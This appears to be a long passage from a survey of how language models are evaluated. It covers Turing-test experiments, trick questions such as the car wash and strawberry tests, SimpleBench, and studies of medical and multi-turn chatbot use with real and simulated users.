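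More time is the most popular explanation, but it has the least support. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the 97 percent to the long conversations. Temtsin and colleagues found that duration had no effect on accuracy, but with only one wrong verdict in their data, they were very unlikely to detect any effect.

Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time more directly by running 396 games on Prolific that lasted at least 15 minutes. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of its games, only just distinguishable from chance. The model had changed as well as the time limit, so its lower score can't be put down to the extra ten minutes. Llama-3.1-405B took part in both versions, and its score with Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 percent. If time had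 no effect, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine. Longer questioning may help a little, but interrogators in these games still did no better than chance after 15 minutes.

The Finnish judges had no time limit either, and their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They asked a median of only five questions, partly because each judge was also answering another judge's questions. A game's length is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly a judge probed. The software also helped the model by instructing it to write about as many words as the human respondent had.

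### Differences that people overlook

Interrogators may fail because the model's messages are so similar to a person's that no judge could do better, or because they miss differences that are there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, set out to distinguish these explanations. People and GPT models read short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings and wrote answers to questions about them. The researchers then showed pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a model, to 3,824 people and to the models. These judges read finished answers and could not ask questions.

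A simple statistical classifier using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's with 98 percent accuracy, and GPT-5's with 93 percent. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's. GPT-5's had little of this extra length, but could be identified by their dense punctuation and lack of typing errors.

People were worse at telling human answers from GPT-5's than from GPT-4's. When they had to pick the human answer in each pair, their sensitivity score (d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises with accuracy) was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. The second score means they were right roughly 55 to 58 percent of the time. GPT-5 scored 2.01 on the same task, or about 85 to 90 percent correct. Its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices, so asking it for advice wouldn't fully reveal how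 to do as well.

GPT-5's written answers still contain evidence of where they came from, but human readers overlook most of it. This finding doesn't directly apply to conversation, because the classifier learned from labelled examples, which a stranger in a chat window doesn't have. Anyone can also easily prompt a model to make typing errors and use fewer commas.

Other evidence on machine judges is mixed. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) found that even simple AI judges beat people at telling human from machine responses, across tasks that included conversation, word association and picture captions. But *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) described an experiment in which seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Those judges could have scored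 so low by calling nearly everyone human, which the forced choice in Zhao and colleagues' experiment prevents.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations into a fixed benchmark, so that such judges can all take the same test. This makes the results more repeatable, but a judge reading an old transcript can't ask questions that the original interrogator didn't ask.

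### Interrogators who know more

In Jones and Bergen's experiments, participants who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at telling people from chatbots. Zhao and colleagues found that regular chatbot users did better when asked to pick out GPT-5's answer, but not when asked to pick out the human's. Participants in both studies were ordinary people who rated their own experience. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, and giving interrogators practice with feedback, to find out whether anyone can reliably tell the two apart.

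Expertise in the subject of the conversation might help more than expertise in AI. Segersven and Henttonen recount an earlier test in which rock climbers questioned a language model that was posing as a climber. It used the right slang and got the facts right, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This can be reconciled with the American finding that questions about human experience are nearly useless. Most people have a rough idea of what being in love is like and will accept a rough description, but a climber knows in detail what fear on a rock face is like and can notice when a detail is missing.

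Friends can judge an imitation using their detailed knowledge of the person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the real author and the system together, and chose the real one in 13 of 20 rounds. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 41 to 85 percent, so they may have been guessing or may have been fairly good at telling the two apart. In another version, the system competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and interrogators preferred the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

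The rules of that game kept the interrogators from using most of what they knew. Everyone had to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers barred personal questions, such as what one person had given another for a birthday, which a friend who suspected an impostor in real life would ask. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a similar test in which people ranked candidate replies by how likely an acquaintance was to have written them. The imitations failed with these judges but did far better with strangers.

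### What detection measures

In 2014 Aaronson's questions showed both that Goostman was a program and that it lacked basic knowledge, as in its reply about the ant's legs. With language models, a question can show one without the other.

The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's games told the model to show limited knowledge. This was necessary because one of the most reliable reasons for judging a party human was that it didn't know something any AI would know. If a model with this persona says it has no idea when the Thirty Years' War ended, the interrogator can't tell whether it really doesn't know or is pretending. Passing the test this way therefore hides both what the model can do and what it can't.

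Being caught is also poor evidence that a model lacks ability. GPT-4.5 had the same training in every game, but interrogators caught it in 27 percent of games with the persona and 64 percent without, a difference that came from one paragraph of instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the model may have lacked the ability to work out unaided what would make it seem human. The Finnish test is evidence that newer models have this ability. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the participants' description of the game and had it write its own role prompt. With that prompt, it fooled about half the judges.

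Jones and Bergen deny that the models passed on simple tricks alone. To pass, a model has to seem more human than the real person in the other window in at least half its games. Slang without sense wouldn't achieve that, as ELIZA's and Goostman's evasions show. This is a good argument that the models can hold a conversation. It doesn't support Dennett's quick-probe assumption, that whatever wins the game must have many other abilities too, because few interrogators asked about anything except daily life. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well AI systems imitated people and how well they scored on conventional measures of performance. That result covers vision tasks as well as language, and the tests were narrower than the unrestricted examination Dennett had in mind, but it is contrary to what he would have predicted.

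Bergen concludes that the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and people's idea of what is humanlike changes as they get used to chatbots. Someone who wants to know what a chatbot gets wrong can leave out the hidden human and the persona and ask for its best answer. A wrong reply is then much more likely to be a real mistake.

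## Trick questions and altered puzzles

Testers can get a wrong reply from a chatbot faster if they first decide what kind of mistake to look for. *It's Not Under the Lamppost* (Doran and Dahl, 2024) describes 17 public online sessions in which volunteers tested digital assistants on one topic per session, such as negation or expressions of time. The sessions had set topics because people told only to "just test it" often make common requests that they already know will work. Even simple questions produced mistakes. When a volunteer asked whether it was Monday or Tuesday, one assistant replied that it was 2:50 p.m. Those assistants are now outdated, but choosing a weakness before writing the question is still good practice, and most of the famous trick questions target one of five weaknesses.

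### Impossible premises

In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter published some nonsensical questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, GPT-3 output the date October 2016. It also gave a record time for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter and Bender picked striking examples, so their list doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed on such questions.

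*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on LessWrong, argued that the result depended on the prompt. It reported that GPT-3, when told to answer "yo be real" to nonsense, could often tell nonsensical questions from meaningful ones. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. A tester can check this by adding questions that are odd but meaningful, such as how many grand pianos would fit on a tennis court. According to a comment under the post, the later models behind ChatGPT and Bing apparently got Hofstadter's own examples right.

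Newer models can still miss that a request is impossible if it looks like an ordinary planning problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 such requests. In one, the user wants to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The wording includes numbers that may prompt a calculation, and a model passes only if it points out the impossibility and offers no plan. Of twelve models from 2025 and 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 54.8 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 percent and MiniMax-M2.7 scored lowest at 8.8 percent.

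The researchers' software rewrote requests until a strong model failed on them and kept the successful traps, the kind of selection Bowman warned about, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use. The researchers also give no human score for comparison. GLM-5.1 refused 27 percent of the requests, but in another 44 percent it mentioned the impossibility and then did the task anyway. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the problem again as a bare question of fact, more than 90 percent of the answers were right. That is less surprising than it sounds, since the models had already mentioned the problem once, but it does make this a failure of performance rather than competence.

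### Counting letters

In 2024 GPT-4o and many other models gave the number of r's in "strawberry" as two. The usual explanation is that a language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. GPT-4's tokenizer can cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece has two r's. The model can only have learned that from text about spelling.

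Tokens make the task hard, but a model can get around this by first writing the word with a hyphen between the letters, which makes each letter a separate token that it can count. OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got "strawberry" right in September 2024. By then the right answer was widely available online, so a different word made a better test. In August 2025, users got GPT-5 to say that "blueberry" has three b's.

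A late-2026 chatbot should count the letters correctly if it spells the word out or runs a line of code. One that replies at once may still miscount, and screenshots don't show how often this happens. The mistake is little evidence of how well a chatbot does other things, because few useful tasks depend on the letters inside a word.

### Old puzzles with a new fact

In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation. The surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. An altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, which leaves nothing to solve. In 2024 GPT-4o and other leading models still answered that the surgeon was the mother, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported the same mistake from some models in 2025. Contamination usually raises a model's score, but here it lowers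 it, because the training data contains so many copies of the original riddle and its answer.

A tester can also add details that sound relevant but aren't, as Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did with school math problems from GSM8K in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis count too. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five and got 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percent, and by about 17.5 percent for o1-preview, one of the strongest models of 2024. Nobody gave the altered problems to people, though, and pupils might make the same mistake because they learn to use every number in a school problem.

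Irrelevant numbers still have some effect on models in 2026. Across the twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested, the models pointed out that a request was impossible less often when it contained more irrelevant numbers.

### The walk to the car wash

A user says they want to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, then asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive because the car has to be there, but the reader has to infer this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, trace the question to a Mastodon post of 15 February 2026, in which four chat assistants all recommended walking.

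Within days, the software company Opper put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich (2026) reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 correctly answered "drive" on a single attempt. In ten further attempts each, only five models did so every time, among them Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly the first time, but on the bad grounds that producing the food a walker burns off would pollute more than driving 50 metres. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

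Changing the prompt can correct this answer, but not reliably. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the bare question 20 times and got no right answers. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result first, the model was right 85 percent of the time. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts with those instructions alone. When they were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

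Later informal tests still found many failures. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* polled 35 models, of which 22 said "walk" and 12 said "drive". *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the newsletter writer chorrocks, scored 21 of 51 runs as clear failures. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word with extended reasoning switched off, so counting them as four independent failures would be misleading. Developers have since replaced the best of the models tested.

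### A controlled test of hidden conditions

A model may answer "drive" without taking the car into account, simply because it favours driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. Li and colleagues test for this by removing the hidden condition that the car must be at the car wash. If the user only wants to buy a gift card there, the car can stay at home and walking makes sense. A model that took the car into account will switch its answer, while one that always favours driving will answer "drive" both times.

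Their benchmark, CORE-100, contains 100 everyday choices, each in two main versions that differ by a few words. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" turns a load too heavy to carry into one a person can manage on foot. Five annotators from a trained pool of 22 judged each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and two further annotators agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They kept 100 of 141 candidates. In July 2026 they gave each of ten models every version seven times, and the models had to pick one of two labelled options.

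Let a be the share of right answers when the hidden condition applies, and r the share of cautious answers, such as "drive", when it doesn't. Balanced accuracy is then (a + 1 − r)/2. A model that always says "drive" has a = 1 and r = 1, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, although it would score 100 percent on a test containing only questions like the car wash one.

| | Right when the condition applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Balanced accuracy |
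|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 70.5% |

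Every model scores higher in the first column than in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes when the condition applied, but it ranks fourth among the models because it often acted as if the condition still applied after the researchers had removed it. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, by half a point. The human score is probably too high, because the researchers kept only the scenarios on which these same raters agreed.

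Most of the remaining errors when the condition applied were in car-wash-type scenarios, where something has to be brought along on the trip. The models got 73 percent of these right, compared with 92 to 100 percent for the other types. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every scenario of this type right, while GPT-5.4 got 47 percent right.

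A separate experiment on seven models with downloadable weights suggests how the mistake comes about. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the probability that each model gave to "walk" and "drive". Six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability at short distances and switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Distance would make no difference if a model treated the car as a requirement. The curve had much the same shape as for a trip to a coffee shop, but was shifted towards driving. For these models, then, the need to bring the car counted towards driving, but a short distance could outweigh it. GPT-OSS-120B favoured "drive" throughout, but only because it leaned less towards walking to begin with.

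The researchers also tried adding an irrelevant remark, such as the colour of the couch's cover. It changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.3 points, so a stray detail alone no longer does much harm, at least when it contains no number that a model could use in a calculation. Prompting the models to think step by step, list preconditions or break down the goal hardly helped. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model produced a reliable improvement, of about 4 points.

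Automatic grading can fail in the same way as the models' answers. The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade some responses after telling it the hidden condition. When that condition no longer applied, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a fixed collection of everyday puzzles and trick questions, and it has the most recent scores. In one of its published questions, someone drops ice cubes into a pan that is frying an egg, and the solver must say how many whole cubes are in the pan after three minutes. The answer is zero because the ice melts, although the question includes numbers that make it look like an algebra problem. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 questions with six options each. Each model answers the whole set five times, and its score is the average.

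SimpleBench's author, Philip of the channel AI Explained, at first wrote that English speakers could score over 90 percent. The benchmark's paper, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, reports a human baseline of 83.7 percent, from nine people who each answered 25 questions. With only 225 answers, that figure is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and by more if the nine weren't typical.

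Models have caught up quickly. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4 in late 2025. Doroshenko reports that Claude Fable then took the lead with 81.9, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 8 September 2026, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6 percent, GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5 and GPT-6 Astra 83.6. The best models now do about as well as the nine people or slightly better, so the page's title is out of date.

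Philip keeps the test questions private, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the rise. But the standard prompt describes the model as an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer", a hint that few users would think to give.

### Marcus and Alexander on larger models

A dispute in 2022 over whether progress like this was to be expected went back to Marcus and Davis (2020), an article in which the psychologist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis listed prompts that GPT-3 had continued badly. In one, the narrator stirs some lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 wrote that this was a bad idea because it kept falling on the floor, then brought up the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. Marcus and Davis added that GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had suffered from "exactly the same weaknesses".

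In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that GPT-3 could already answer many of the questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2. He expected larger models to answer the ones GPT-3 still got wrong, without the need for a fundamentally new kind of system. Marcus replied that later models might well pass the published examples but would keep making the same kind of mistakes, because they had learned patterns in text without a model of the world.

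The listed examples support Alexander's position. By 2022 a newer version of GPT-3 could finish the lemonade story sensibly, with the ash making the drink bitter and the narrator pouring it away. Hofstadter's nonsense questions apparently stopped working soon afterwards. The rise in SimpleBench scores is stronger evidence, because its questions were not on anyone's published list.

It is much less clear that models improved because they got larger. Developers also began to train models on examples that people had written or rated, and later trained them to reason at length. On SimpleBench, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced as its largest chat model, scored 34.5 percent, while o3, a model trained to reason, scored 53.1 percent. In the distance experiment by Li and colleagues, the largest of four Qwen3 models had eight times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest,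 yet all four recommended walking to the car wash in all six wordings.

Marcus was right that new mistakes would keep turning up. Nearly four years later, most leading models got the car wash question wrong, though it needs no special knowledge. This supports his explanation less strongly, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are still language models and got all the related scenarios right.

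### Telling a repair from a memorised answer

When a model starts getting a famous question right, its developer may have fixed the underlying weakness, or the answer may have entered the training data. In 2022, critics suspected OpenAI of adding answers to GPT-3's training data. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) recounts that GPT-3 had said it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. An article in Mind Matters (2022) retried earlier failures and concluded that OpenAI was employing about 40 people to clean up answers by hand. But in the description the article quotes, OpenAI said only that about 40 contractors labelled data for further training. Such data might teach a model general lessons or particular answers, and retrying the old questions can't show which.

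New questions can. Take an invented case in which a model fails the car wash question in all 20 attempts, and its successor gets it right in all 20. A tester writes 40 unpublished questions with the same kind of hidden condition, such as whether to walk or cycle to a shop that will repair the user's bicycle. The tester also writes a twin of each without the condition, in which the user only wants to buy a bicycle bell. These are some results the tester might see, all of them made up:

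| | Car wash question | 40 fresh variants | 40 twins without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0% | 30% | 95% |
| Successor with a general repair | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Successor with a memorised answer | 100% | 30% | 95% |
| Successor that always brings the vehicle | 100% | 95% | 30% |

The generally repaired model scores 5 points lower on the variants than on the original question. The model with a memorised answer scores 70 points lower, and does no better on the variants than the old model did. Forty variants are enough to tell these two apart, since the exact 95 percent intervals are about 83 to 99 percent for 38 right answers and 17 to 47 percent for 12. Repeating the original question wouldn't distinguish them. The last successor has no large gap either, and only the twins show that it follows a crude rule.

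A model may also score lower on the variants because they are harder than the original. The tester should therefore have people answer both. If people score 20 points lower on the variants, a similar drop in the model's score is not evidence of memorising. The variants also have to be new for each test, to avoid contamination.

The actual results for Claude Opus 4.6 look like what a general repair would produce in this respect. It answered the car wash question correctly in all ten of Opper's runs, as well as all the related scenarios in CORE-100. However, it did show the weakness that the twins are designed to detect.

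### People fall for trick questions too

Defenders of chatbots often object that people get trick questions wrong too. Opper had the data company Rapidata put the car wash question to 10,000 people, who chose between two buttons, and only 71.5 percent chose "drive". Some of the rest may have clicked without reading properly. The trained, paid raters for CORE-100 chose the right action 96 percent of the time when a hidden condition applied, though these questions were selected because the raters agreed on them. Human error evidently depends a great deal on attention.

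Wunderlich concluded that GPT-5, which answered correctly in seven of ten attempts, was about as reliable as the average person. But the human figure is the share of people who were right on one attempt, and most people would presumably give the same answer if asked again, whereas GPT-5 changed its answer between attempts. Ten attempts are also too few for a close comparison, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate from 35 to 93 percent.

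People often overlook false premises. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and most people answered "two" even though they knew it was Noah. People notice the error at once when the question names Nixon instead. GPT-3's mistake in giving a date for moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt was closer to overlooking Nixon than overlooking Moses, because the premise was obviously false.

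Alexander made a related point with interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria held in Soviet Central Asia in the 1930s. Luria told villagers with little schooling that there were no camels in Germany, then asked whether a certain German city had any. Some wouldn't reason from the premise and said they had never been there. Their answers don't show that they couldn't think, and Alexander wanted the same caution for language models. This is a good reply to someone who infers from one silly answer that a chatbot has no intelligence, but it doesn't help a user who has followed a chatbot's bad advice.

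If most people get a question wrong, a chatbot's failure on it can't show that the chatbot is brittle. Fewer than three in ten of the people who answered the car wash question in a hurry got it wrong, while 33 of the 53 models got it wrong every time.

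## Chatbots that pass exams and fail with ordinary users

Most people consult a chatbot to get help, not to expose its mistakes. They describe a problem in their own words, often leaving something out, and then have to decide whether to believe the reply. Several studies have compared a model's accuracy by itself with the accuracy of people using it, and the two can differ greatly.

### The Oxford medical study

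*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios in which someone falls ill, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Participants read up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice.

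The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, a control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so its success rate was somewhat below half. The groups did not differ reliably in choosing the right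 action.

The 94.9 percent figure may make the models look slightly better than they were. A response counted as right if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so longer lists were more likely to count, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups filled in the same form. But the participants were reading about symptoms on a screen, and people in pain might question a chatbot more or less carefully than they did.

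The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have replaced all three they tested. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) gives some evidence about a later model, but it scores answers to real patients' questions and follow-ups, not what patients do with those answers. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the opening questions and 59.0 by the third question in a conversation. GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to about 9. The follow-ups may be harder than the opening questions, which would explain part of the drop.

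### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the models' knowledge went missing.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

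Accuracy fell by 18 to 32 percentage points before the model gave its advice, and by at least another 31 between the advice and the participant's answer. Command R+ scored lowest of the three models when tested alone and highest in conversation, though the conversation scores have margins of error of about 6 points either way.

Some of the first loss occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left little room for a different diagnosis. Doctors learn to interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues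 think a medical chatbot will need the same skill.

The models also made mistakes that had nothing to do with missing facts. Two participants described the bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The second loss came when people chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were right. Of the conditions participants listed in the end, 38.7 percent were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have deliberately held back a detail and later used it to check what the model suggested, which is a small, sensible example of open-ended probing.

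Exam scores would not have predicted these results. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions about a condition while the people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. MedQA has little construct validity as a test of giving advice, though it may have good construct validity as a test of medical knowledge.

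### Exam questions turned into conversations

The Oxford participants had an open question with many possible answers. ChatBench, in which people chatted with a model before answering MMLU questions, allows a stricter comparison because the question and its four options are the same with and without a user. Chang and colleagues collected 7,336 conversations about their 396 questions and also asked each model every question 50 times without a user.

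The correlation between a model's own accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. Some scatter was inevitable because each question came up in a limited number of conversations, but the researchers calculated that the correlation would still have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two accuracies had really been the same.

Only 34 percent of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, with the user typing more or less the original question, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. The effect is clearest for questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. In more than 300 conversations about these questions, the participant still ended up with a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36 percent of those conversations. It gave no clear answer in 43 percent and a wrong answer in 21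 percent, often because the participant had asked a vaguer question.

Most of this loss therefore happened before the model replied, whereas people in the Oxford study lost at least as much after the reply as before it. The answer format probably explains the difference. Someone given four options can match the model's reply to one of them, while the Oxford participants had to judge for themselves which of several illnesses was plausible.

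Users also sometimes helped the model do better than it did alone. Among questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong alone but a participant got right, it gave the right answer in 49 percent of the conversations, so something in the participant's wording had helped. When people answered first by themselves and then with a chatbot, they corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and changed only 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. This looks much better for chatbots than the Oxford result, but the baseline here was people's unaided knowledge, whereas the Oxford control group could use the web.

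### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In ordinary conversation, people often leave something out at first and add it later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects models by splitting up 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems.

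In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. Separate messages then add the snowball fight with his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that responds as soon as it has a rate and a target will answer three hours, then have to correct that after the message about melting.

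The researchers tested 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by an average of 39 percent. The new wording was not the main problem, because the models kept 95.1 percent of their original score when all the pieces came as a list in a single message.

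Splitting the instructions mainly made the models less consistent. For each instruction, the researchers defined aptitude as the 90th percentile score across the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. Splitting lowered aptitude by 16 percent and raised unreliability by 112 percent. Good and bad runs of the same split instruction differed by about 50 points on a 100-point scale, so one good result in such a conversation is weak evidence that the next attempt will go well.

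The transcripts suggest that models guess at missing details, answer too early and then build on the wrong answer. In a further experiment that supports this, GPT-4o scored 59.1 on four of the tasks when the user split the instructions across several messages. It scored 76.6 when the user ended the conversation by repeating all the instructions, and 90.9 when it received the same list in a new chat. The model had the same information in the last two cases, so the earlier conversation lowered its score by about 14 points.

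The paper won an award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in April 2026. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that the committee discussed the models' age and judged the conclusions still relevant. Retests on newer models support those conclusions. In February 2026, The Decoder reported in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* that Laban's team had found an average drop of 33 percent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

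*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models, scoring them from 0 to 1. When instructions were split, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least, by 0.137, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o, which is about two years older. Grok 4.5 scored highest on whole instructions, but its score fell more than Luna's when they were split, so a ranking on whole instructions doesn't show which model handles a conversation best.

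They also replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it rewrite its last answer. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the loss, so the model's earlier replies were part of the problem. In tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers but made 15 percent of the right ones wrong. Coding scores fell overall, perhaps because a model needs to see the code it has already written.

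Training seems to work better. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught models to hold off answering in the early turns, which raised the accuracy of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on split instructions from 44.7 to 71.7 percent. Access to documents helps less. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that looking things up improved the answers but left a gap between whole and split questions. The lookup method that did best on whole questions lost the most when questions were split.

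### What a simulated user can prove

A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user in these split conversations and revealed one piece at a time. The 39 percent drop shows that models handle the same information worse when it arrives gradually, which should hold whoever is typing. It does not estimate how much worse chatbots do with the public. That would also require studying how often people split their requests and what they do about a wrong early answer.

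Laban and colleagues expect losses to be larger with real users, because their simulated user always stayed on topic and eventually supplied every fact. But a real user might also reduce the loss, for example by objecting to the three-hour answer at once or starting a new chat.

Two of the studies with real people also tested simulated users, and the simulated users did better in both. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in their ten scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the human participants, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. Chang and colleagues found that their simulator greatly overestimated people's accuracy because it didn't make human mistakes. Training it on real conversations with GPT-4o raised its correlation with people's results from 0.41 to 0.63, so even the improved version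 was a rough guide. Both studies used models from 2024 to play the user, and a newer one might imitate people better.

### Failures that users let pass

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Ordinary users usually don't, which limits what their experience can reveal. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied this in WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting others publish what they typed. Language models read the transcripts and marked those where the user hadn't got what they wanted. The first version covered 196,704 transcripts, and a revision covered 100,000.

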